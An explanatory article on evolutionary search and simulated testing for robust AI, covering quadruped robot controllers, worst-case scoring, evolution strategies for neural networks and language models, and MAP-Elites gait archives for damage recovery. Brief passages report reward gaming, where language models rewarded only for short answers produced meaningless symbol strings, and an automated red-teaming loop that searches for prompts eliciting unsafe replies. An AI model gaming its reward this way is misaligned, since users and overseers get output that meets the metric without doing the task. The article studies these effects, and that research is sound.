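# Evolutionary search and simulated testing for robust AI systems

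## Robustness, evolutionary search and simulation: the basic ideas

In evolutionary search, a program produces many variants of a design, scores them, keeps the better ones and repeats the process with those. Engineers have used this method since the 1960s, and artificial intelligence researchers now apply it to the programs that steer robots, the layout of neural networks and the tests that such systems must pass. The search needs many trials, so researchers run most of them in a simulator, a program that computes how a machine and its surroundings would behave. They hope to improve robustness, which is how well a system's performance holds up when conditions differ from those of the design stage.

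### Anticipated and unforeseen conditions

The running example is a four-legged robot, the Unitree Go2, a commercial model about the size of a dog. In *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning, which is training by trial, error and reward, to produce a controller for this robot. A controller is the program, here a neural network, that turns what the robot senses into commands for its motors. In reinforcement learning it is called a policy. Suppose the robot goes outdoors, where it meets a patch of ice, then loses the use of a leg, and finally steps into a coil of fencing wire in long grass.

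The designers roughly anticipated the ice by varying the simulator's friction between 0.5 and 1.5 during training. On real tiled stairs with a friction of 0.38, below that range, the robot survived all 85 steps, while controllers from three earlier training methods survived between 12 and 24. The manufacturer's own controller also survived all 85, though more slowly. The robot completed its outdoor trials, some of them on ice, without a fall. So a controller can cope with values somewhat outside its training range, provided the quantity in question was varied during training.

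A broken leg is harder to represent, because designers have to decide what "broken" means. In *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026) give every joint a health value between 0 and 1 and multiply its motor command by that value, so a joint with health 0.3 carries out 30% of the command. A second network estimates these values from the last ten steps of commands and movements and sends them to the controller. They tested a simulated Go2 on flat ground with one to eight of its twelve joints weakened or dead. An ordinary controller scored 12.4, one trained with damaged joints scored 18.2, and one that also received the health estimate scored 36.1. On a cube-stacking task for a robot arm, however, training with damaged joints but no health estimate gave a slightly lower success rate than ordinary training. Zhang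 and colleagues criticize earlier work for covering only predefined failures such as locked joints. Their method covers many more degrees of damage, but still only one kind. Health values can't represent the change in a robot's weight and balance when a leg snaps off.

The wire is an unforeseen condition, meaning one that the designers neither included in training or tests nor represented in the simulator's settings. The obstacles in Wu and colleagues' simulator were solid blocks between 5 and 27.5 centimetres high, and no combination of friction, block height and joint health produces a loop that tightens around an ankle. This goes a step beyond what economists call Knightian uncertainty, in which nobody can put a probability on an outcome, because the designers had not listed this outcome as a possibility at all.

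Researchers cannot design a test for a truly unforeseen condition, because choosing the condition means having thought of it. The nearest substitute is a condition that they know about but the simulator lacks. In *TransCurriculum*, Mishra, Raj and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller Unitree robot, the Go1, ten times on each of four real surfaces. It succeeded in 90% of runs on carpet, 70% on grass, 60% on pebbles and 50% on broken rocks, and its speed fell from 4.1 metres per second on carpet to 1.5 on broken rocks. They attribute the failures partly to loose and yielding ground that the simulator did not model. Ten runs per surface are too few to establish a difference in success rate between pebbles and rocks, but the overall decline is fairly clear.

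### What a simulator computes

A physics simulator moves forward in small slices of time. At each slice it takes the current state s (the position and speed of every part of the robot), the motor commands a and a set of adjustable settings θ, and it computes the next state:

s′ = f(s, a, θ)

Wu and colleagues' simulator divides each simulated second into 200 time slices. The controller issues 50 commands per second, so each command lasts for four slices.

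The settings θ are the environment parameters. For the Go2 they include friction, the shape of the ground, a payload within a kilogram of normal, motor strength between 80% and 120% of nominal, and a delay of up to 20 milliseconds between command and movement. In a driving simulator, θ would include the weather and the behaviour of other road users. Fixing every entry of θ gives one environment, which *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) calls a level, as in a video game.

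Simulation takes little time or computing power and doesn't put physical robots at risk. Mishra and colleagues simulated 4,000 copies of their robot at once on a single laptop graphics processor and completed 400 million steps in about four hours. At five milliseconds a step, that is roughly 23 days of robot time.

Simulators are fast partly because they leave things out. *LEAP* (2026) describes a navigation controller for the Go2 robot that learned in a simplified world without leg contacts, where the robot "cannot trip, slip, or lose its balance". A search in that world will never find a stumble, however long it runs. The researchers then tested the controller in a more complete simulator. Even in the most complete simulator, a robot behaves differently than it does in the physical world, a difference known as the reality gap.

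### Average-case and worst-case robustness

With θ in hand, robustness becomes something one can calculate. Write V(π, θ) for the score that controller π can expect in the environment with parameters θ. One measure is the average over conditions,

A(π) = Σ p(θ) · V(π, θ)

where the sum runs over the settings the designers care about and p(θ) is the weight they give to each. The other is the worst case,

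W(π) = min V(π, θ), over all θ in a set Θ

where Θ is the set of conditions that the controller should withstand. Terminology varies on this point. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) reserves "robust" for the worst case and treats domain randomisation, the practice of drawing θ at random during training, as the pursuit of a good average.

The two measures can disagree about which controller is better. Here are made-up scores for two controllers on three surfaces, with equal weight on each surface:

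| | Dry concrete | Wet grass | Ice | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 95 | 90 | 25 | 70 | 25 |
| Controller B | 70 | 65 | 60 | 65 | 60 |

Controller A has the higher average, while B has the better worst case. The average also depends on the weights p(θ), which someone has to choose, and that choice can determine which controller ranks higher. If ice makes up half of what the robot will meet and the other two surfaces a quarter each, A's average drops to 58.75 and B's to 63.75, so B has the better average as well as the better worst case.

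Good average performance doesn't guarantee good performance in any particular hard setting, as Dennis, Jaques and colleagues point out in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020). Designing for a single set of conditions is even riskier. *Sample Complexity of Robust Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2021) proves that the best controller for one model of the world can do about as badly under another model as an arbitrary controller would.

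The worst-case score W has the opposite problem, because a single impossible setting can determine it. If Θ includes a sheer wall, every controller scores zero, and W no longer distinguishes a good controller from a useless one. Dennis and colleagues show that the same problem occurs in training, where a program designed only to make the agent score badly ends up building mazes with unreachable exits. Even without impossible settings, Θ can be too wide. Lanier, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Feasible Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning for Underspecified Environments*, note that too broad a set makes the agent overcautious, while too narrow a set leaves it exposed to reasonable values outside the set. Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, address this by limiting Θ to dynamics within a fixed statistical distance of the ordinary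 simulator. As a compromise between the average and the worst case, Wu and colleagues evaluate a controller by averaging only the lower half of its scores on each type of manoeuvre.

Neither formula accounts for the coil of wire, because both cover only settings of θ. A controller could therefore have excellent values of A and W and still fall the first time it meets a loop of wire.

### One generation of an evolutionary algorithm

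Suppose every candidate controller is a neural network with the same layout, so a list of numbers, its weights, describes it completely. The algorithm starts with 100 random lists. It runs each controller in the simulator under, say, twenty settings of θ and records how far the robot walks before it falls. The mean of the twenty distances is the controller's fitness, the score that evolutionary search uses for selection. The algorithm then discards the 80 least fit controllers and replaces them with altered copies of the other 20. To alter a copy, it adds a small random number to each weight, and it may also combine two parents by taking some weights from one and some from the other. Each generation takes 2,000 simulated walks, so 500 generations take a million.

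The best fitness never falls if the survivors stay in the population unchanged and their scores contain no noise. To select for worst-case robustness, the algorithm only needs to use the lowest of the twenty distances instead of the mean, although the worst case is then only the worst of the twenty settings it tried.

There are many variants. The first evolution strategies, a branch of the field that dates from 1965, had one parent and one altered copy and kept whichever scored higher. Modern ones draw on every copy, good or bad. In the version that Dailey, Schweighofer and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution Strategies Paradox*, study, the algorithm adds random changes ε₁ to ε_N to the parent's weights w, scores the N copies, and then moves the parent:

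w ← w + (α/N) · Σ Zᵢ εᵢ

Here α sets the size of the step, and Zᵢ is copy i's score, measured in standard deviations above or below the mean of all copies. The update moves the parent towards changes that scored above the mean and away from those that scored below it. With only 30 copies per generation, this rule can fine-tune language models with billions of weights.

Dailey and colleagues found that the parent kept improving in these runs even though, for most of the training, all 30 copies scored worse than it did. Their explanation is that in a space with so many dimensions, any sizeable random change does harm, and does about the same amount in every direction. A small part of the effect varies between copies, depending on whether the change also pointed in a useful direction. The weighted sum keeps that part and averages away much of the rest. When the group moved the parent only in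 the direction of the best copy, it still improved, but more slowly. "Keeping the better ones" can therefore mean keeping the better directions of change, even when no single variant is worth keeping.

Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, uses more information. It calculates for every weight how the score would change if that weight moved slightly, and it shifts all the weights accordingly. For this it needs an unbroken chain of differentiable steps from the weights to the score. Evolutionary search needs only the score, so it can work with a fall that either happens or does not, and with a simulator that nobody can differentiate. (Reinforcement learning can handle such scores too, by estimating a gradient from the results of sampled actions, but its usual methods still differentiate the controller itself.)

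In *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale*, Sarkar, Fellows and colleagues (2025) used this freedom to train a language model that computes entirely in whole numbers, with up to 1,048,576 variants per generation. Its error in predicting unseen text was 3.40 bits per byte, against 3.58 for a conventional model trained by gradient descent. The models also differ in design, so the figures do not isolate the effect of the training method. Sarkar and colleagues also prove that in very large networks, with small enough random changes, the evolutionary update approaches the gradient. The two methods may then change a network in much the same way, though evolution needs less information and far more trials.

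Evolution can also change a network's structure. Adding a layer or rerouting a connection is a discrete step with no gradient to follow, but an evolutionary algorithm can make the change, train or run the result, and compare scores. The survey *Neural Architecture Search* (2018) describes how, once networks had millions of weights, researchers used evolution to choose the architecture (the layers, operations and connections) and gradient descent to train the weights. The recent results with language models suggest that researchers divided the work this way partly because of the computation required.

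### Designing, testing and repairing

The score V(π, θ) depends on a controller and an environment. Evolutionary search can vary either one, which gives it four main uses in work on robustness.

| What evolves | What the search varies | What earns a high fitness |
|---|---|---|
| Controllers | The weights of a network with a fixed layout | A good score over the chosen settings of θ |
| Architectures | Layers, operations and connections | A good score once the weights have been trained |
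| Environments | θ, for use in training | Difficulty from which the controller can still learn |
| Tests | θ or another input, with the system held fixed | Failure of the system |

The search produces both training environments and tests as values of θ, but they serve different purposes. A staircase too steep for any robot to climb is a poor training environment because the robot learns nothing from it, though it may still be a useful test if the aim is to find the limits of the robot's abilities.

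The four uses fit into one loop. For the robot dog, a first search produces a controller that walks well across the chosen range of friction, load and terrain. A second search holds that controller fixed and varies θ until the robot falls. It might find a failure that combines low friction, a full payload and a descending staircase. The designers then train the controller further, including such combinations in the training. They also have to repeat the second search, because the repair may have moved the weakness to other conditions.

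The loop can also test systems that have no legs and involve no physics. Samvelyan searched a simulated football game for positions in which a strong AI team plays badly, and found one that led the team to shoot into its own goal. The thesis also applies the loop to language models. The prompt text replaces θ, a second model judges how unsafe the reply is, and the repair is further training on the prompts that the search found. After that training, a repeated search succeeded much less often.

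A search over θ can only find values for settings that already exist, so a new kind of condition usually enters the loop because a person thought of it. In *Bridge the Gap* (2025), for example, researchers wanted a Go2 to cross a footbridge that vibrates underfoot. Simulators with rigid ground lack this motion, so they added a surface that oscillates up and down. They trained 15 controllers, covering five gaits and three training conditions, and tested them on a real vibrating bridge that none had encountered. The controllers trained on the oscillating surface clearly outperformed those trained only on rigid ground.

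## Evolving controllers that keep working when conditions vary

While scoring candidate controllers, a search can vary their weights, the conditions they meet, or both. Evolution strategies vary the weights in every generation, and as a side effect they favour controllers that still work when their weights change a little. Those controllers may still fail on ice or under a heavy load, so designers usually have to vary these conditions during scoring as well.

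### Average fitness over a cloud of weights

Write F(w) for the fitness of a controller with weights w, and σεᵢ for the random change that an evolution strategy makes to copy i. Every entry of εᵢ comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so σ sets the size of the changes. The update rule given earlier used standardised scores. With the raw scores Fᵢ = F(w + σεᵢ), it becomes

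w ← w + (α / Nσ) · Σ Fᵢ εᵢ

Suppose a controller has a single weight of 2.0. With σ = 0.5, four copies with ε = 1.2, 0.4, −0.6 and −1.0 walk 9, 7, 4 and 4 metres. Multiplying each ε by its copy's distance and adding the results gives 10.8 + 2.8 − 2.4 − 4.0 = 7.2, and dividing by Nσ = 2 gives 3.6. If the step size α is 0.05, the weight rises to 2.18, because the copies with larger weights walked further. Standardising the scores first keeps their units from affecting the size of the step.

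The rule improves the average fitness of the copies, which can differ from the fitness of the original. The copies form a cloud around w. If p(v; w) is the normal density of that cloud at weights v, the average is

J(w) = ∫ F(v) p(v; w) dv

Only p depends on w. The slope of a normal density with respect to its centre is p times (v − w)/σ², and since v = w + σε, that factor equals ε/σ. Therefore

∇J(w) = (1/σ) · E[F(w + σε) ε]

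where E is the average over all possible ε. The sum in the update rule estimates this average from N samples, so each step moves w uphill on J, apart from sampling noise.

Suppose fitness depends on a single weight. It is 10 on a narrow peak, within 0.1 of one value, 8 on a plateau, within 1 of another value far away, and zero everywhere else. With σ = 0.5, a copy made from the centre of the peak stays on it with probability 0.16, so the average fitness there is about 1.6. A copy made from the centre of the plateau stays on it with probability 0.95, for an average of about 7.6. An algorithm that scored only the original would choose the peak, whereas the evolution strategy ranks the plateau far higher. With σ = 0.05, however, the averages are 9.5 and 8.0, so the peak wins. The two averages are equal at a σ of about 0.08.

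### Do evolved controllers tolerate weight changes better?

Lehman, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator*, tested this on small artificial problems and on a simulated humanoid. On the artificial problems, the preference for robust weights could lead to a solution with lower fitness. On a ridge that rises but gets narrower, an evolution strategy with a large σ stopped partway because too many copies fell off the sides further on. On a ring of high fitness around a hole, it settled in the middle of the hole, where fitness is lowest, because most of the copies landed on the ring. The copies can therefore do well on average even when the controller at their centre does badly. This matters because engineers normally use the central controller.

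Lehman and colleagues compared three methods for training the humanoid: an evolution strategy, a genetic algorithm that copied the best 5% of its candidates with random changes, and TRPO, a reinforcement learning method that follows gradients. Each method trained the same network of about 167,000 weights until the humanoid walked competently, scoring about 6,000. They then took ten controllers per method, made 1,000 altered copies of each with σ = 0.02, and divided the copies' median score by the unaltered controller's score. By this measure, the controllers from the evolution strategy were significantly more robust than the others.

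TRPO came second, ahead of the genetic algorithm, although TRPO never makes random changes to weights. So evolving a controller isn't enough to make it tolerant of weight changes, and the evolution strategy's advantage probably comes from averaging over a wide range of them. The genetic algorithm could only train with changes about a ninth as large, because larger ones ruined too many of its candidates. The comparison favours the evolution strategy in one respect, because the test used the same noise level, 0.02, that the strategy trained with.

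A short reply, *Evolution Strategies Converges to Finite Differences* (2020), argues that the method is an ordinary slope estimate. Finite differences estimate a slope by changing the input slightly and measuring how much the output changes. The proof replaces F(w + σε) in the update with the difference F(w + σε) − F(w) and shows that the effect of this replacement vanishes as the number of copies grows. The proof is correct, but its differences span the same distance σ as the cloud, so they estimate the slope of the average J, as the method does. Lehman and colleagues reserve the term "finite differences" for tiny steps, which estimate the slope of F at a single point. The disagreement is therefore mostly about terminology and doesn't affect the humanoid result.

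### Why tolerance of weight changes is not tolerance of environmental changes

A robot controller's weights normally stay fixed after training, while friction, load and slope keep changing. Let V(w, θ) be the score with weights w under environment parameters θ. An evolution strategy that uses only one value of θ averages V over w and gets no information about other environments. For example, a controller trained only on dry concrete might repeat a fixed gait without using its foot sensors. Small changes to its weights would hardly affect its gait or its score on concrete, but the robot would still fall on ice.

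The two kinds of tolerance do overlap. If the last layer of the network is linear, shrinking all its weights by 20% has the same effect as motors that deliver 80% of their normal strength. In *Flat Reward in Policy Parameter Space Implies Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Lee and Yoon (2025) make a more general argument, connecting a flat reward around the weights with robustness to altered actions, and that in turn with robustness to altered dynamics and rewards. In simulations, they found consistent benefits in all three respects. Lehman and colleagues had left this question open. The argument should apply best when a change in the world has much the same effect as a change in the robot's actions, as with a weak motor. It applies less well to a loop of wire around an ankle, because no small change in the robot's actions has a similar effect.

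It is more direct to average over weights and conditions together:

J(w) = Σ p(θ) · E[V(w + σε, θ)]

with p(θ) as before. Now a controller gets a high fitness only if its altered copies do well across the chosen conditions. The designers still have to decide how many conditions each candidate should face, and how long to keep the same ones.

### How many conditions, and how often to change them

*Moderate Environmental Variation Promotes the Evolution of Robust Solutions* (Milano, Carvalho and Nolfi, 2017) studied both questions with a standard control problem, in which a cart on a track has to keep two hinged poles upright. The study added a slope of up to 15 degrees and friction between 0 and 0.30, and varied the starting position and speed of the cart and poles. In its algorithm, each of 100 parents produces one altered offspring and the best 100 of the 200 survive, so it doesn't use a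 cloud.

Each run was limited to 50 million trials, so testing each candidate under more conditions left fewer generations. With 100 candidates per generation, a run lasts 2,500 generations if each candidate is tested under 200 conditions, and 20,000 if each is tested under 25. The table gives the best average scores, out of 1,000, that Milano and colleagues obtained when they tested the evolved controllers on 1,000 random conditions. A dash marks a combination without a reported score.

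| Conditions per candidate | Same conditions throughout | New conditions every generation | New conditions every 100 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95 | 130 | – |
| 25 | – | 710 | 760 |
| 50 | 646 | 699 | 745 |
| 200 | 659 | 617 | 679 |

Controllers that evolved under one condition at a time were close to useless. Candidates that evolved under fixed conditions needed about 200 of them and still did worse than candidates that faced 25 changing conditions. The best schedule replaced the set of 25 conditions every 100 generations, though all intervals from 10 to 200 generations gave statistically similar results. Changing the conditions every 100 generations also gave the best results when all runs lasted 5,000 generations, so differences in budget don't explain the advantage.

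Milano and colleagues propose that keeping conditions the same for a while helps because new conditions make different mutations useful, and selection needs time to retain those mutations before the conditions change again. To check whether some sets of conditions were simply lucky, they evolved copies of the same populations in 100 different environments, and no environment gave a special boost. They then measured how much each line of descent changed over time. Both genes and behaviour changed most when the conditions changed every 100 generations, and the lines that changed more tended to perform better, with correlations of about 0.5. This fits the explanation but is weak support for it, since a line of descent cannot improve without changing.

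The tests drew slopes and friction values from the same ranges as the training, and the network received both values as inputs. So the experiment shows that a controller can handle new combinations of anticipated conditions when it can sense two of the main ones. The result is useful in practice because testing each candidate under 25 conditions was enough to produce fairly general controllers, although the number of possible conditions was practically infinite.

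### Circuits that fit one chip and one temperature

An experiment in hardware gives an example of what evolution does without such variation. In the 1990s Adrian Thompson of the University of Sussex evolved a circuit on an FPGA, a chip whose internal connections software can rearrange. He loaded each candidate onto a real chip and measured how well it worked, instead of using a simulator (Thompson, 1996, *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*). According to Elektor's *Circuit Shorts* (2021), the task was to distinguish a 1 kHz signal from a 10 kHz one without a clock or any external components. Evolution found a solution after thousands of generations. Some parts of the circuit looked unnecessary, but it did not work properly without them.

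A circuit without a clock has to measure time by its own electrical delays, which shift with temperature and differ slightly between chips of the same model. Thompson's fitness score rewarded good performance on one chip at laboratory temperature, so a design scored no higher if it would also work on a second chip or at a higher temperature. This is over-fitting, in which a design matches the cases used for scoring so closely that it may fail on others.

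Tech Briefs reports a measured case of over-fitting to temperature. Engineers evolved an AND gate at 27°C. This circuit should switch on only when both inputs are on, but as they heated it towards 180°C, it gave a false response that grew with the temperature. They then evolved a separate gate for 180°C.

One remedy is to measure each candidate at several temperatures and average the results. Thompson and Layzell later used this method to obtain circuits that withstood temperature changes, according to Milano and colleagues. NASA's *EHW Approach to Temperature Compensation of Electronics* instead describes evolving several circuits and using each for a small part of the temperature range. Specialised circuits avoid the compromises of a single general one, but the system must then measure the temperature and switch between them. To handle variation between chips, one could similarly score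 every candidate on several chips and average the results.

### Evolution strategies for language models

*Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) popularized this form of evolution strategy. For years, researchers used it on networks with a few million weights at most, often with 10,000 or more copies per generation. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models with up to 8 billion weights, using 30 copies per generation.

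Randomly changing that many weights takes a lot of computation. Sarkar and colleagues reduced it with EGGROLL, a method that builds the change to each weight matrix from a few vectors, often only two. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, two vectors need 8,192 random numbers instead of 16.8 million. In *EGGROLL, Unrolled*, Kaya and Hashemi (2026) calculate that at this size the method adds only about 0.1% to the sampling variance. Their version tests each random direction once instead of twice, and it outperformed EGGROLL in equal time in 11 of 14 experiments, on models of up to 14 billion weights.

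Qiu and colleagues also report that evolution strategies are less prone to gaming the reward. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model to give short answers, using a reward that depended only on length. They compared an evolution strategy with GRPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that scores several answers to the same question against one another. With little or no penalty for drifting from the original model, models trained with GRPO sometimes produced short strings of meaningless symbols. Models trained with the evolution strategy never did, although they had no such penalty. Their reward also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.004 to 0.008 over four runs per setting, compared with 0.038 to 0.062 for GRPO.

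Qiu and colleagues argue that a trick that earns a high reward usually works only for very particular weights, so the altered copies around it score badly and keep the average low. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *replacing rl w parameter based evolutionary strategies* doubts this, seeing no obvious reason why cheating would be more sensitive to weight changes than honest work. The commenter suggests measuring how quickly the reward falls as the weights of cheating models are changed. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) provide some theoretical support for Qiu and colleagues. They derive a link between the flatness of an optimum and the accuracy of the reward there, and use it to steer gradient training towards flat regions. If they are right, flatness helps against gaming, but designers can get it without evolution.

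Dailey and colleagues altered models 300 times at each of many noise levels. Before fine-tuning, the average score hardly depended on the noise level. After 500 steps of training on Sudoku puzzles, copies altered at the training noise level scored several standard deviations below the parent. The parent was therefore not in the middle of a plateau as wide as its cloud of copies, so the example of the peak and the plateau fits language models less well than the humanoid. Training with much less noise produced some copies better than the parent, but the model improved more slowly because small irregularities in the scores hid the difference between good and bad directions. Qiu and colleagues' result on gaming may still hold, but it comes from one model and one simple reward, and the reason for it is uncertain.

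Qiu and colleagues' claim of higher accuracy has held up less well. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target, they found that evolution strategies beat GRPO for all seven models they tried. Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, found GRPO ahead in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by no more than about four points. Much of the disagreement comes from the GRPO baseline. For the same 1.5-billion-weight model on Countdown, Qiu and colleagues' best GRPO result was 14.8%, while Abdi and colleagues got 56.4%.

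Abdi and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy damaged abilities the model already had. As training on Countdown continued, accuracy on an unrelated test of common sense fell by about 10% from its best level, but it stayed stable under GRPO. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, trained a 4-billion-weight model on four tasks in turn and saw a similar but smaller effect. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell from 77.5% to 73.8% with the evolution strategy and rose to 78.3% with GRPO. However, its score on a test of following instructions rose by 2.2 points with the evolution strategy and fell by 1.3 with GRPO.

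The weights themselves moved about 90 times as far as under GRPO, and Hoy and colleagues explain this as a random walk. The 30 copies per step are far too few to cancel the noise in billions of directions, so after T steps the weights have drifted a distance of about

α · √(dT/N)

where d is the number of weights. With their step size of 0.00075, the formula gives 87 after 100 steps and 173 after 400, and they measured 87.3 and 173.0. Almost all of the movement is therefore noise. Dailey and colleagues estimate that for a 7-billion-weight model, each unit of useful movement comes with about 15,000 units in irrelevant directions. It is surprising that the models work at all after this, and it suggests that they tolerate most random changes to their weights very well.

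Researchers disagree about whether the drift causes the forgetting. In *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that a small share of larger weight changes produced the gains on the target task and that, with suitable training settings, other abilities mostly survived. They attribute the earlier losses to over-fitting to small training sets. Abdi and colleagues and Hoy and colleagues used only 200 examples per task, but their GRPO runs used the same number and showed less forgetting, so training set size can't be the whole explanation. Training length matters too. Hoy and colleagues saw sharp losses on earlier tasks after 300 steps per task and much smaller ones after 100.

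Ba and colleagues also found that the evolution strategy had an advantage in the variety of answers. They let each model answer the same question up to 32 times and counted a success if any answer was correct. After training on grade-school mathematics, GRPO models did worse than the untrained originals in 15 of 18 comparisons, at both 16 and 32 attempts. Models trained with the evolution strategy did better than the originals on average, although GRPO gave the larger improvement when only one attempt counted.

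## Keeping an archive of different solutions to recover from damage

A controller that copes with every slope and surface in its training may still fail if the robot loses the use of a leg. Cully, Clune and colleagues measured this on a real six-legged robot in *Robots that can adapt like animals* (2014; published in *Nature* in 2015). A standard hand-designed gait moved the intact robot at 0.24 metres per second, but only at 0.03 after one leg lost power.

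Evolving a gait doesn't by itself give the robot a fallback, because selection tends to fill the population with close relatives of the best candidate, which rely on the same legs. Designers can include broken joints in training, as Zhang and colleagues did, but then they have to decide in advance what may break. Cully and colleagues instead stored thousands of good gaits that use the legs differently, so that a damaged robot could look for one that hardly needed the broken leg.

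### Rewarding novelty

The idea grew partly out of work on another problem, which Lehman and Stanley (2011) call deception in *Abandoning Objectives*. Suppose a robot's fitness in a maze is its closeness to the exit when time runs out. If the correct route first leads away from the exit, a robot that has started along it scores lower than one stuck in a dead end beside the exit. Selection then removes the candidates that could have led to a solution.

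Novelty search drops the fitness score and rewards behaviour unlike anything the search has produced before. Lehman and Stanley described a maze robot's behaviour by its final position and measured novelty as the average distance to the k most similar behaviours:

N(x) = (1/k) · Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

Here μ₁ to μₖ are the k nearest behaviours in the current population and in an archive of earlier ones. With k = 2, a robot that stops 1 and 3 metres from its two nearest neighbours scores 2, and one that stops 10 and 12 metres away scores 11. The algorithm breeds from the highest scorers. It also adds every sufficiently novel behaviour to the archive, so a robot that stops where earlier ones did gets a low score.

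On a hard maze, novelty search produced a robot that reached the exit in 39 of 40 runs. The same algorithm succeeded in 3 runs when it selected for fitness and in 4 when it selected at random, so fitness gave no useful guidance. Measuring novelty by final position suits a maze because the walls limit where a robot can stop, but novelty search works poorly when the range of possible behaviours is very large. It also rewards a new way of falling as much as a new way of walking, so its archive is a poor source of replacement gaits.

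### Filling the archive

Quality-diversity search looks for many good solutions of different kinds. Its best-known algorithm is MAP-Elites, which *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes in detail. The designers choose a fitness score and a few descriptors, which are numbers that describe how a solution behaves. They divide the range of each descriptor into intervals to form a grid of cells. The algorithm evaluates some random solutions and puts each into its cell. It then repeatedly picks a stored solution at random, alters a copy, and measures the copy's fitness and descriptors. It stores the copy in the matching cell if that cell is empty or holds a less fit solution, which the copy replaces.

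In a made-up example, a four-legged robot's fitness is its speed, and the two descriptors are the shares of time that its left and right front feet spend on the ground. Each share can be low (under a third), medium or high (over two thirds), which makes nine cells.

| Gait | Origin | Left foot | Right foot | Speed (m/s) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Random | 50% | 50% | 0.10 | Stored in medium/medium |
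| B | Random | 60% | 40% | 0.14 | Replaces A |
| C | Random | 90% | 20% | 0.05 | Stored in high/low |
| D | Copy of B | 20% | 90% | 0.08 | Stored in low/high |
| E | Copy of D | 50% | 60% | 0.20 | Replaces B |
| F | Copy of C | 80% | 30% | 0.04 | Discarded, slower than C |

The archive now holds C, D and E. A search that kept the three fastest gaits would hold E, B and A, which all use both front legs about equally. If the left front leg breaks, those three will probably all fail, but D may still work because it barely uses that leg.

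The fastest gait, E, descends from D, which was slower than its own parent. Mouret and Clune argue that such detours are common, because a solution for one cell is often a good starting point for another. Cully and colleagues found support for this when they compared 20 million simulated gaits from MAP-Elites with 20 million generated purely at random. MAP-Elites filled about 13,000 cells with gaits averaging 0.22 metres per second, while random generation filled about 8,600 with gaits averaging 0.06.

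Some cells stay empty, either because no solution can have that combination of descriptors or because the search never finds one. The algorithm can't aim for a particular cell because it has to run a solution to measure its descriptors. The algorithm can also fill an archive with failures instead of solutions, as Samvelyan does for game-playing agents and language models.

### Finding a gait for a damaged robot

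Cully and colleagues used a six-legged robot with 18 motors and defined each gait by 36 numbers. The descriptors were the shares of time that each leg touched the ground, rounded to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 cells. Fitness was the distance the robot covered in five seconds. They ran MAP-Elites for 40 million simulated gaits, which took about two weeks on one 16-core computer. Testing that many gaits on the real robot would have taken more than six years of walking. The finished archive held about 13,000 gaits, each with its simulated speed.

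After an injury these speeds are mostly wrong, and the robot has to find out which ones still hold. It does so with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives every gait a predicted speed and an uncertainty. The model assumes that similar gaits have similar errors. After some trials, the predicted speed of gait x is

μ(x) = P(x) + kᵀK⁻¹(m − s)

P(x) is the speed of x in simulation, and m and s list the measured and simulated speeds of the gaits tried so far. The vector k contains the similarity of x to each of those gaits, and the matrix K contains their similarities to one another, with a small allowance for measurement noise.

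After a single trial, the formula lowers each gait's prediction by the shortfall in that trial times the gait's similarity to the tested one, so one bad trial can rule out a whole family of similar gaits. Suppose the robot tries a gait with a simulated speed of 0.40 and reaches only 0.05, a shortfall of 0.35. With Cully and colleagues' settings, a gait that differs by 0.25 in one leg's ground contact has a similarity of 0.75. If its simulated speed was 0.36, its prediction falls to about 0.10. A gait that never uses a leg on which the tested gait always stood has a similarity of at most 0.06, so a prediction of 0.30 falls no lower than about 0.28.

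The robot next tries the gait with the highest value of μ + 0.05σ, where μ is the expected speed and σ is the uncertainty. Because the weight on σ is small, the robot chooses mostly by expected speed. It stops when the best measured speed is at least 90% of the best speed still predicted for any gait, or after 20 trials. It reached the 20-trial limit in only 2 of 240 experiments.

For each of six conditions, the researchers ran 40 physical experiments, five with each of eight separately evolved archives. The table gives median speeds after adaptation.

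| Condition | Hand-designed gait (m/s) | After adaptation (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 | 0.32 |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| One leg without power | 0.03 | 0.22 |
| One leg missing | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Makeshift repair of one leg | 0.12 | 0.30 |

In the four conditions with an unrepaired injury, the robot needed a median of 8 trials and 66 seconds. In 90% of the runs it took between 3 and 16 trials.

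The hand-designed gait is a weak baseline because it cannot adapt. Cully and colleagues ran a more informative comparison in simulation, removing each leg in turn and allowing 17 trials. The full method reached 0.26 metres per second. Trying gaits from the archive at random reached 0.21. The same kind of statistical search, run directly over the 36 numbers without an archive, reached 0.04. So most of the benefit comes from having the archive, and a smaller part from choosing the trials well.

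### Why nobody had to model the damage

The simulator contained only an intact robot on flat ground. An injury showed up as a lower speed than expected, and the robot never had to work out what had broken. When it lost its middle left leg, the gaits that still worked included some that had hardly used that leg. The same approach could apply to the robot with fencing wire around its ankle. It would detect that it had slowed down and try gaits that rely on the other legs. One of these might work, or the trials might pull the loop tighter.

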